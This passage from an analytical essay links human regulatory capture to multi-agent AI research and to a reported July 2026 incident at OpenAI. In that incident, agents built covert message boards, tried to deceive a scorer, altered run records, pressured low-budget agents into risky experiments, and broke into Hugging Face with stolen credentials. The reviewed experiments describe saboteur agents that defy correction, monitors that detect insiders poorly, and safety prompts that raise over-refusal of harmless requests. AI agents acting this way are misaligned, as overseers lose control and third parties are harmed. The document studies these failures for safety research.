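An organisation can also come to serve one part's interests without anyone forging an account or inventing a supporter. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If every member of a large group receives a benefit whether or not they helped win it, each has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group is more likely to act, especially if one member would gain enough to justify securing the benefit alone.

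Suppose a government considers a rule that would bring one firm 10 million and cost a million people 20 each. The public would lose 20 million, twice what the firm gains. The firm would find a campaign costing 1 million worthwhile if it raised the rule's chances by more than 10 percentage points. A citizen who spends even 5 on opposing it needs to reduce those chances by

$$\frac{5}{20} = 25$$

percentage points to break even, and one letter among a million people will not do that. Merely finding out about the rule may cost more than 20 in time.

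The losers could, in principle, pay the firm to give up the rule. If each contributed 15, the firm would receive 15 million, more than the rule is worth to it, and each loser would still save 5. But a citizen who paid nothing would save the full 20 if the others paid, so few would contribute. The size of the total loss matters less than whether any one loser has enough at stake to act. If the same 20 million fell on four hotel chains, each would lose 5 million and have good reason to hire a lawyer, even if the other three did nothing.

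Olson thought large groups could overcome this by compulsion or by "selective incentives", benefits that only contributors receive. A farmers' association might sell cheap insurance to its members and spend part of their fees on lobbying. The theory does not easily explain why people join campaigns from conviction, since they don't compare the cost of a letter with its effect on their own 20.

George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). His central claim was that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Stigler noted, for example, that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.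 In return, an organised industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need.

He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. This pattern fits a contest between interests, but it also fits the simpler explanation that farming states had more legitimate need for heavy trucks. Later events also complicated the theory. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and much of trucking in 1980, over strong opposition from firms that had benefited from the old rules.

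### A stricter standard of proof

An industry's gain from a rule does not prove that it captured the regulator, because a good rule can have winners too. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars had diagnosed capture too readily. They asked anyone who alleges it to show three things:

1. what the public interest would require, stated so that evidence could prove the account wrong;
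2. that policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry intended the change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The third requirement excludes a regulator that is merely mistaken, or that reached the industry's view independently. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. In weak capture, the industry reduces the value of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. In strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency.

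The xz case easily meets their standard, but the Barings case does not. Everyone agrees that the xz program should not contain a backdoor, and Tan deliberately added one. At Barings, Leeson deceived managers into paying for losses they would have stopped had they understood them, but there was no lasting shift in the bank's policy toward something he wanted.

To meet the standard, the company running the booking site would first need an estimate of how much computing its website ought to use, made without the purchasing service's figures. It would then have to show that spending had exceeded the estimate, and that the service's notes and forecasts had helped to cause this. Intention is hard to prove in a regulated industry because nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened if a firm had had a different motive. In a composite AI system, the company can sometimes approximate this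 test by giving a copy of the component another goal and comparing the results.

Olson's problem also takes a different form there. The nine bounded services have nothing at stake, so they have no incentive to leave the work to one another. The company can assign one of them to check the orders, which a million citizens cannot arrange so easily among themselves. But if the company scores that service only on how fast it approves orders, every careful check lowers its score, which recreates the citizen's disincentive to make the effort. In the organised anarchies that Cohen and colleagues described, attention may go elsewhere even without such a penalty.

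### The cases nobody records

In both histories, others gave the insider a position, or let them keep it, because they seemed useful, and that position made further persuasion largely unnecessary. The people around them had little time or reason to look, and those who noticed something often lacked the power to act. Stigler's airlines didn't need to deceive anyone, but they too gained by paying closer attention to the rules than the passengers who paid for them did. An actor's position and other people's inattention recur in these cases at least as clearly as persistence does.

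A few famous cases cannot show how often persistence succeeds, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Most failures leave no public record. When a maintainer ignores a pushy stranger, or a settlement clerk queries a trader's first false entry, nobody writes an official report.

The Barings judgment offers a rare, limited comparison with other firms. The court found that small brokers in Singapore usually put one person in charge of both the front and back offices, and that doing so increased the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. Many firms evidently had this arrangement, which looks reckless in hindsight, without a well-known scandal. Their record does not make the arrangement safe, because even if it seldom tempts anyone, it may remove the main obstacle for those who are tempted.

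The record also omits attempts that succeed completely. If Leeson's bets had recovered and he had quietly closed account 88888, Barings might have remembered him as an excellent trader. If Freund had not pursued his technical problem, Tan might still have been a trusted maintainer months later. Most known cases involve an insider who got far enough to do something notable and was then caught. Anyone generalizing from them would overestimate how often attempts get that far and miss how often successful ones stay hidden. Experiments avoid part of this bias because the researcher places the deviant member in the group and records every run, including those in which nothing happens.

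## Experiments with one deviant agent among language-model agents

In an experiment, the researcher decides which member of a group is deviant and what goal it has, and can repeat the trial with an ordinary member in its place. Several teams have run such experiments with language-model agents. Most measured how much worse the group performed, which is evidence of disruption. Only a few used designs that could show whether the group moved toward the deviant's goal.

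### Blocking agreement

One simple test is a game in which agents have to meet at a point on a line. Each starts at a random whole number from 0 to 20. In every round it sees where the others are, sends them a short message and picks its next position. The group succeeds if all the ordinary agents reach the same number within ten rounds. An additional agent, the insider, has the hidden goal of preventing this.

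In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the game with three ordinary agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The three agreed in 95% of games when a fourth ordinary agent took the insider's place. An insider with hostile instructions lowered this to 86%, and one trained for the purpose lowered it to 83%. The researchers told the agents to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and tried ten mixtures. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, the group agreed more often with an insider than without. That may well be chance, since each mixture had only 50 games per condition.

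Some of the same researchers then built a stronger insider. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on three agents based on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, and agreement fell from 46% of games to 14%. These agents were also easier to disrupt, as they failed to agree in more than half of games even without interference.

Disrupting the group took little skill. An insider that named positions at random cut agreement to 30%. One that always went to whichever end of the line was furthest from the others cut it to 24%, an effect about two thirds as large as the trained insider's.

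The researchers also tried groups of four to eight ordinary agents, which reduced the insider's share of the group from a fifth to a ninth. The insider lowered the share of groups that agreed within 20 rounds by 24 to 33 percentage points, depending on group size. Even after 50 rounds, 62% to 66% of the groups with an insider had not agreed, compared with 36% to 48% of those without one. The results varied too much between batches of games to show whether larger groups resist an insider better.

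In all these games, the insider only had to stop the others from agreeing. It was not trying to persuade them of any position of its own, so the results are evidence only of disruption.

### Pressing a chosen answer

The same team's second experiment did test steering. Three ordinary agents and an insider answered a multiple-choice exam question, read one another's arguments and answered again, for three rounds in all. Only the ordinary agents' final answers counted toward the majority vote, so the insider had to persuade at least two of them. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random, and the insider always argued for it.

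Over 1,200 debates, the ordinary agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%. In at least 68.5% of the debates, their majority chose the answer the insider was arguing for. Without an insider, the majority failed to find the right answer in only 31% of debates, and nothing drew those errors toward one option. Ju and colleagues therefore observed steering. The insider's target also changed from question to question, and the group's answer usually changed with it, so the experiment comes close to the test for capture in which an investigator gives the suspected component another goal.

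Persistence accounts for only about 8 of the roughly 44 percentage points by which accuracy fell. An untrained insider that pressed the same wrong answers through the same three rounds lowered accuracy only to 61%. The rest of the drop came from the trained insider's greater skill at persuasion. Christiano expected an influence-seeker to outthink whatever might suppress it, but here the insider's underlying model had 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the agents it misled had 9 billion each. A component may not need greater general ability to capture a system if it is good at persuading the other agents.

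The insider was also hard to identify. A monitoring model that read the debates identified it correctly 13% of the time. In debates with no insider, the monitor accused an agent 20.5% of the time, so an operator who acted on its accusations would often have removed an innocent agent.

Accuracy fell by 38 to 53 percentage points on four sets of questions that the insider had not trained on, so its skill was not specific to one exam. But the debating group always had three ordinary members, which made the insider a quarter of the group. That happens to be about the share at which the human groups studied by Centola and colleagues abandoned their conventions. Nobody has repeated the debate with nine ordinary agents, so we don't know whether one insider could steer a group the size of the booking site's.

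The debate also differs from the booking site because its agents could consult only their own knowledge and each other's arguments. On the booking site, a coder that doubts a claim about computing prices could look up the price, if the company lets it.

### Teaching the others to hold their ground

Ju and colleagues tested several defences, including a version of LeBlanc and colleagues' rule that members discard extreme values. Exam answers have no numerical order, so each agent instead ignored the one dissenting colleague whose answer had the least support. This rule raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 46%. With two other filters, which hid messages from colleagues that seemed unsure or unreliable, accuracy was 32% and 37%.

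The proof behind the original rule does not apply to language-model agents. It assumes that members average what the filter leaves, but a language-model agent reads the remaining messages and can then give any answer. Filtering by support can also remove correct answers. Once the insider has persuaded one agent, two agents support the insider's answer, and a third may discard the message of the only other agent that is still right.

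Retraining the ordinary agents worked much better. The researchers collected cases in which the agents were under attack and trained their model to prefer the answer the same agent had given in a debate without an insider. Accuracy under attack then rose to 69%, almost as high as the 71% the retrained agents reached without an attack. The retrained agents also scored 68% against an insider that another team had trained, up from 43% before retraining.

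This resembles adding an anchor in the models of influence, since the agents learn to give more weight to their own judgement before anyone presses them. Their accuracy without an insider rose slightly, which suggests they didn't also learn to ignore good arguments. An important limit is that the researchers never retrained the insider against the hardened agents. A persistent component that could adapt might find other arguments that work.

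### Groups that lean by themselves

A group can also move in one direction without any deviant. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a two-word version of the naming game. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and nobody tells it to seek agreement across the whole group.

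The study builds on work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who found that such groups can develop a collective preference even when individual agents have none. Flint and colleagues varied the size of the group, using four models and eleven pairs of words. To study large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

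Agents based on GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the individual agents started with nearly the same preferences. In one case, Llama agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other.

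A composite made from many copies of one model may therefore drift toward something that no component is pursuing, much like Drexler's tropisms.

Such a lean should also affect how large a committed minority needs to be. Scripted minorities have overturned naming conventions among language-model agents, and a rough calculation suggests that the required size could vary enormously. Suppose a share $c$ of a large group always uses a new word, and a share $x$ of the ordinary agents currently uses it. A randomly chosen partner then uses it with probability

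$$u = c + (1-c)\,x.$$

Say each ordinary agent remembers its last three partners and uses the new word if at least two of them did. The share of ordinary agents using it then settles where

$$x = 3u^2 - 2u^3.$$

If $c$ is below one ninth, the equation has a solution with only a few converts, and the old word survives. Above one ninth, the only solution is $x = 1$, so everyone switches. Changing how many partners an agent needs to have heard the word from represents a lean for or against it:

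| Partners out of three that must have used the new word | Committed share that converts the whole group |
|---|---|
| One | Any share at all |
| Two | Just over 11% |
| Three | About 67% |

A single purchasing service among ten would fall just short in the middle case, though in so small a group it might succeed by chance. More generally, a captor pushing in the direction of a model's existing bias may need almost no support, while one pushing against that bias could fail even with half the group on its side. An operator could not tell which case applies from the number of deviants.

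### Instructions that spread from one agent

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a project manager and an engineer that controlled a robot. After the agents had begun their normal work, the experimenters sent a harmful instruction to one of them, but never to the manager or the engineer. The instruction therefore normally had to pass from agent to agent before one of them carried it out.

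The researchers tried five OpenAI models from 2024, with 36 runs for each. The robot carried out the harmful action in 42 of the 180 runs without a defence, or about 23%. The smallest GPT-4-class model, GPT-4o mini, accounted for 18 of these. Agents usually reworded the instruction when they passed it on.

An outsider chose the action that the group performed, so this was steering, but only of a single action. Like the fungus that directs an ant's last climb, the instruction did not have to adapt to anything afterwards. The first agent to receive it didn't need to be persistent either, because once other agents had accepted the instruction, they could carry it out without the first agent.

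Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence on every agent. One was a general safety instruction. The other, which they call a "vaccine", was a false memory of safely handling a different harmful request. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses or stays wary, and an active version, in which it also warns the other agents.

To see what these defences cost, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted.

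| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Agents that warned one another policed the group to some extent, as honeybees do and the services on the booking site do not. But with the newer of two GPT-4o versions, the safety instructions also reduced the acceptance of harmless requests, from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and to 17% with the active one. Services on the booking site that behaved like this would reject many of the company's own unusual requests.

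The vaccines avoided that loss of cooperation on average, but they did not work reliably for every model. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini, which still produced the harmful outcome in half of its runs. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, because a group could accept fewer of them and still do its ordinary work well.

### A supervisor outside the group

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five ordinary ones and compared several ways of combining their work. They made the malicious models in four ways, from hostile instructions to training that rewarded bad answers, and tested them on ten sets of tasks. The malicious model tended to give wrong, misleading or unsafe answers but did not pursue a particular outcome, so the experiment measured disruption.

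The damage depended heavily on how the group made decisions. In a routing system, another program sends each question to the model that looks most suitable, and that model answers alone, so no other model can correct a bad answer. In one such system, a malicious model cut the share of mathematics problems solved from 74% to 26%. When a malicious model of the same kind joined a debate, the share was about 65%. Routing systems lost 13.8% of their performance on average.

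The debate result looks much milder than the one in *Persuasion from Within*, but Yang and colleagues had not trained their malicious models to win over a group, and giving a bad answer is different from getting three other agents to adopt it.

The researchers then added a supervisor that scored each model's first answer and disabled the lowest-scoring models before the group began to collaborate. Outside supervisors restored about 97% of the original performance on average. Remedies that used no outsider restored about 4.5 percentage points less. In debates, though, letting the members vote on whom to exclude worked about as well as a supervisor. One of the two supervisors was a copy of the model the researchers had used to make the five ordinary members, so it did not need to be more capable than they were.

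Recovery was lower on a benchmark for refusing unsuitable requests, at around 89%, and about 75% in the worst case. The supervisors could also detect the malicious models fairly easily, because those models gave poor answers. The purchasing service on the booking site, however, might forecast prices better than any other component and never receive the lowest score. Jia Tan's early contributions to xz would also have passed such a check.

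### Where the deviant sits

Ju and colleagues directly tested the effect of position by running the meeting game on different networks. Each network had five ordinary agents and one insider, and agents could see only those they were linked to. For each network, they ran 800 games with the insider and 800 with an ordinary agent in its place.

| Insider's position | Agreement without an insider | Agreement with the insider |
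|---|---|---|
| Linked to everyone, who are also linked to each other | 38% | 18% |
| At the centre of a star | 24% | 2% |
| At the edge of a star | 80% | 88% |
| In a ring | 11% | 2% |
| In the middle of a chain | 13% | 3% |
| At the end of a chain | 3% | 4% |

Agreement almost disappeared when the insider was at the centre of a star network, where it was the only link between the other agents. The same insider did no harm at the edge. The centre was then an ordinary agent instructed to be stubborn, which gave the others a fixed point to converge on. The agent at the centre can therefore either protect the group or expose it. Agreement was rare in the chain networks to begin with, so they are weak evidence of what an insider could do.

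A much smaller experiment, described in the blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, looked at roles instead of links. Six coding agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini, had to carry out and write up a study of random networks. One agent coordinated the work and randomly assigned the other five their roles as auditor, analyst or one of three simulation leads. In six runs, one agent had private instructions to distort the results in particular ways and to persist even if the coordinator objected. Five control runs had no saboteur.

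When the saboteur led the simulation, it mostly disrupted the study. In one run, the auditor found the distortion in the saboteur's code before the code had produced any data. The coordinator demanded a correction six times, the saboteur refused each time, and the team handed in an incomplete study instead of using data from that code. In another run, the coordinator and the saboteur each wrote programs that kept overwriting the other's work. Nobody had told the agents to build such defences.

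The saboteur had more success as the analyst. The auditor noticed that the saboteur had altered the figures and objected that the change was undocumented. The saboteur documented the change without removing it, and the auditor approved the result. The auditors in these runs tended to check whether colleagues had followed procedure, and less often whether a change made scientific sense.

The saboteur did the most damage as the auditor. It rewrote the other agents' simulation code, and when they reversed its changes, it put them back. It altered the code at least six times, and the final data were its distorted version. The saboteur therefore steered the group's work, at least in one study, and its position resembled Leeson's double role at Barings.

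The saboteur was equally persistent in every role, so the comparison suggests that what it could achieve by persisting depended on its position. But eleven runs are very weak evidence. With five roles assigned at random in six runs, the saboteur would be the auditor about once on average, and it could succeed in a single trial even if auditors succeeded only 5% of the time. The author also used one model and one task, and warns that the results need replication. The runs are best read as examples of what can happen, because they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often it does.

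### Worse conduct without a captor

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that division of labour can be enough to make a group of agents behave worse than a single agent. A company that saw this in its ten services might suspect a captor when there was none. The study compared single agents with organisations of agents that shared a goal, on twelve tasks in which worse conduct could bring a better business result. Ten were consultancy projects based on US enforcement actions against companies, and two were software projects.

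In the consultancy projects, organisations based on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. "Ethics" meant following the published principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. Some of the difference arose because single agents refused to take part more often, but 78% of it remained when the researchers counted only proposals that attempted the task. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

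The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, often did it without considering the wider consequences. Agents with a broader role raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. In one software project, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had designed a more balanced system.

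This bears on whether ordinary parts resist. In the sabotage runs, the auditor and the coordinator objected when another agent broke an explicit specification. In Shen and colleagues' organisations, the objectors had no power to stop the work and the others could bypass them, so a captor in such a group might not have to silence anyone.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference nearly vanished in the consultancy projects and in a software project on treating sepsis, but it stayed as large as before in the other software project, a news recommender. The researchers found no general difference for the two GPT models they tested. Better training of the individual agents can therefore help the group, but not reliably.

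### What nobody has tested

| Experiment | Ordinary agents | Length of a trial | Source of the deviant's goal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 3 | Up to 10 rounds | Instructions or training | Disruption |
| Ju and colleagues, meeting game | 3 to 8 | Up to 50 rounds | Training | Disruption |
| Ju and colleagues, debate | 3 | 3 rounds | Training | Steering of single answers |
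| Peigné and colleagues | 6 | One task | A message from outside | Steering of one action |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 | One question or task at a time | Instructions, training or direct changes inside the model | Disruption |
| *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* | 5 | One study | Private instructions | Disruption or steering, depending on the role |

These trials were short, and even 50 rounds of the meeting game concern a single decision, while an agent capturing the booking site would have to steer many different projects over months. No insider earned a better position by first behaving well for a hundred tasks, the way Jia Tan did. The researchers also didn't regularly clear the agents' memories, so the experiments don't show whether an insider's gains build up faster than resets remove them.

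Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model, so they provide little evidence on whether diversity protects a group, as Drexler expects. Yang and colleagues tested a pool of five different models on mathematics problems, and a malicious member lowered performance in five of eight settings. This test is useful, but it covered only one kind of task and included no attempt to steer the group toward a chosen answer.

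In every case the experimenters also supplied the deviant's goal, so the results show what a deviant can do once it exists, but not how often ordinary training or use would produce one. A goal that arose by accident might be weaker or less consistent than a planted one. It might also be harder to detect, since nobody would know which agent to watch.

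## How coordinators arose among OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, coordinators emerged among agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart, and no experimenter had planted them. During a security test, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the agents' messages and the records of their reasoning. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research.

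One agent directed projects that involved hundreds of others. Whether this was capture depends on where the group's goal came from and what happened when coordinators dropped out.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. The test's developers had not intended that. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a limited computing budget, and some budgets lasted for days.

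Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways around the rules. Those that pooled their findings worked out the flags within hours without using the flaws. But they had read the published paper on the test and believed a scorer would examine the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool this scorer.

OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of their further work improved their scores.

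### From a request for help to delegated work

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other notes in a shared store of software packages since May. The company's technical report describes one from 12 May, in which an agent in training asked whether any other agent could supply a missing file. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual activity to agents using the store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue.

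Heavy use by the agents brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased the board. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the problem did not know the board existed.

Testing resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, some agents had started a new board. That night, an agent that didn't know about it started another, which became the main one. This agent called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

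Roughly ten hours after that first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. It also passed on the group's mistaken belief that the scorer was strict.

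PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments over the next few days, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. The founder and its successor had the same task, so the successor's larger computation budget probably explains much of why it became the coordinator. An agent about to run out of computation has to hand over its projects, while one with days left can assign work and wait for the results.

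### How much one agent directed

While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could be between about 17% and 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200.

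That is a long reach, but it doesn't take a dominant coordinator to produce it. Suppose each assignment an agent receives has a 10% chance of coming from one particular source. The chance that at least one comes from that source is

$$1-0.9^3 \approx 0.27 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

for an agent that receives three or four assignments. Other busy agents might therefore have reached just as many of their peers.

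The traffic on the board looks like a busy exchange of information in which orders were a small part. Axios instead describes PHASEONE[big] as the new boss of a "sprawling hierarchy".

| Kind of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share of those sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
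| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The table probably understates the number of orders. The program sorted messages mainly by how they began, so it would count an order inside a reply as a reply. At least one assignment from PHASEONE[big] was inside a reply.

### Runs given up for the group

Some experiments that could teach the group about the scorer required an agent to risk failing its own task. It might crash, or end its run before it could use what the others learned. At first, agents volunteered without being asked. On 9 July, one agreed to try something that might crash it permanently. It promised to report back but sent no further messages, and the other agents warned each other not to repeat the attempt.

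PHASEONE[big] made this more systematic. It often made a long-running agent a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into running an experiment. The recruiter usually argued that the recruit had nothing to lose because its record already showed an improperly obtained flag. The agents called such a recruit "poisoned".

One poisoned agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already worthless and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but fairness and its promise favoured going ahead. It seems to have agreed, though the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

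The pressure fell on agents near the end of their budgets, but also on one called EARLY[big], which had a very large budget left. It worried about forfeiting its own chance, but other agents told it to go ahead. It eventually decided that the sacrifice was rational because its prospects were close to zero anyway.

An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to run these experiments unless it thought it had already failed. The recruiters' argument therefore depended on the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

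Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that resisted a recruiter. The closest case is agent 49903, which had first proposed one type of these experiments. It prepared a risky version for the end of its own run, then removed it minutes before submitting, after estimating that the danger to its task outweighed the small benefit. Nobody is known to have been pressuring it at the time.

PHASEONE[big] and many other agents considered themselves poisoned, and the experiments were supposed to solve that problem. Other agents therefore stood to gain from the shared project too, although using their runs for it resembles extraction.

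### The attack on Hugging Face had other leaders

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might help, and asked the board whether anyone had login details. Some agents began searching, and the next day one called 38148c found working login details and posted them. This evidence from the investigators supports a smaller claim than the one Luisa Rodriguez makes in a narrated account of the incident, where she calls the board's founder "basically the ringleader" of the attack on Hugging Face.

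The same agent made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the effort. The share rose to more than 90% within the day, although some may have joined only briefly. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, gained much deeper access and soon became an important coordinator. It and several others assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the attack.

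PHASEONE[big] was not among the main coordinators. It sent some assignments, mostly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems would turn out to be connected to the machinery of the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest, while the attack went on. (The record of its run ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have stopped.)

JAN183411 also had a large budget, but unlike PHASEONE[big], it became prominent because it had a result that the other agents all wanted to build on. An agent that solves a shared problem early knows what needs doing next, so others naturally ask it for work. Neither JAN183411 nor PHASEONE[big] needed to deceive anyone to become a coordinator, and OpenAI had not assigned either of them the role.

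At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. The eleven coordinators that an automated analysis identified as most important to the attack had all stopped by early that day. The investigators think an outside process probably killed the agents, because none of them had discussed many agents running out of budget at the same time. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

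### How far to trust the figures

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating seven questions they had agreed with the company beforehand. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and most of what happened after 13 July, although agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI could redact confidential material, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they point out.

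The three investigators obtained records of about 1,300 agents, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. They caught several errors in the analysis, suspect that others remain, and warn that it may overstate how coordinated the incident's agents were.

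This matters more for the figures on coordination than for the number of agents or messages. The estimate of how many assignments PHASEONE[big] sent compares counts from two methods. The investigators also had every record searched for team structures, but ran out of time to use much of the results.

### Four explanations

The agents may have worked together because a coordinator captured them, because they already shared a frustration, because the board preserved their goal as individual agents ended, or because training had taught them to defer. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different outcomes when part of the system disappears.

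| Explanation | If the coordinators disappear | If someone wipes the board |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator captured the group | The group loses its direction | The coordinator rebuilds the board and resumes its project |
| The agents shared a frustration | Other agents carry on, and some begin to coordinate | Agents with the same problem start another board |
| The board kept the goal alive | Later agents continue from the notes | The project ends, or starts again from nothing |
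| Training taught the agents to defer | Agents follow whoever gives orders next | Agents look for other agents to work with |

Both things happened in July, though not under controlled conditions.

### Did a coordinator capture the group?

The best evidence for capture is that PHASEONE[big] steered at least one project, getting agents to do things they would probably not have done otherwise. One line of experiments on the scorer had largely stopped after the morning of 9 July. PHASEONE[big] read the old reports, decided that the work was a priority, and appointed one agent after another to lead it. After many failures, a recruit succeeded early on 11 July with technical help from at least half a dozen others, and revealed part of how the scorer ran.

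But a coordinator captures a group only if the group's work follows the coordinator's goal, not just its schedule. PHASEONE[big] had the same main goal as the agents it directed, and many of them were already working on the same projects when it arrived. It complained of too much duplicated work, which is a management problem.

PHASEONE[big]'s goals differed from the group's in two ways, which gives a weak version of the experiment in which an investigator gives the suspected captor a different goal. It hoped to reach the machinery of the test through Hugging Face, while most of the others wanted information about the scorer. The attack didn't shift toward that aim, and it continued after PHASEONE[big] lost interest. PHASEONE[big] was also more interested in altering the records of agents' runs. More than 15% of its assignments concerned this, a larger share than in the board's activity as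 a whole.

The agents' own reasoning also gives little evidence of capture. An automated analysis tagged every motive expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely, but the gap is too wide for moderate errors to explain.

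The sudden stop on 12 July is a poor removal test for the attack's coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment. Activity fell when the coordinators disappeared, which is consistent with their having directed everything, but it would also have fallen if they had contributed nothing. The surviving agents also had less reason to continue, because the attack had found little about the scorer by then.

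On 13 July the remaining agents returned to an earlier target, OpenAI's package store, and an agent called CDA23 became an important coordinator of that work. It may also have coordinated what was left of the attack on Hugging Face. The group could therefore replace its coordinators within about a day, which is hard to reconcile with any one of them having captured it.

### A frustration the agents already shared

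Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the tasks, but they account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents that solve a task stop, so those with impossible ones also had more time to find the board. Either way, the board filled up with agents that were stuck.

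About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on one model, a research prototype that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Agents built on the same model and stuck on similar problems tend to have the same ideas. For example, two boards appeared within about six hours of each other, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. Two agents also separately thought of giving themselves a mailbox. The different kinds of critics that Drexler describes would have been less likely to reinforce one another like this.

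Frustration can explain only part of why agents joined, because most frustrated agents never did. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, 6,000 agents would have been stuck, five times as many as ever used the board. An agent also had to keep trying long enough to find the board, and OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident.

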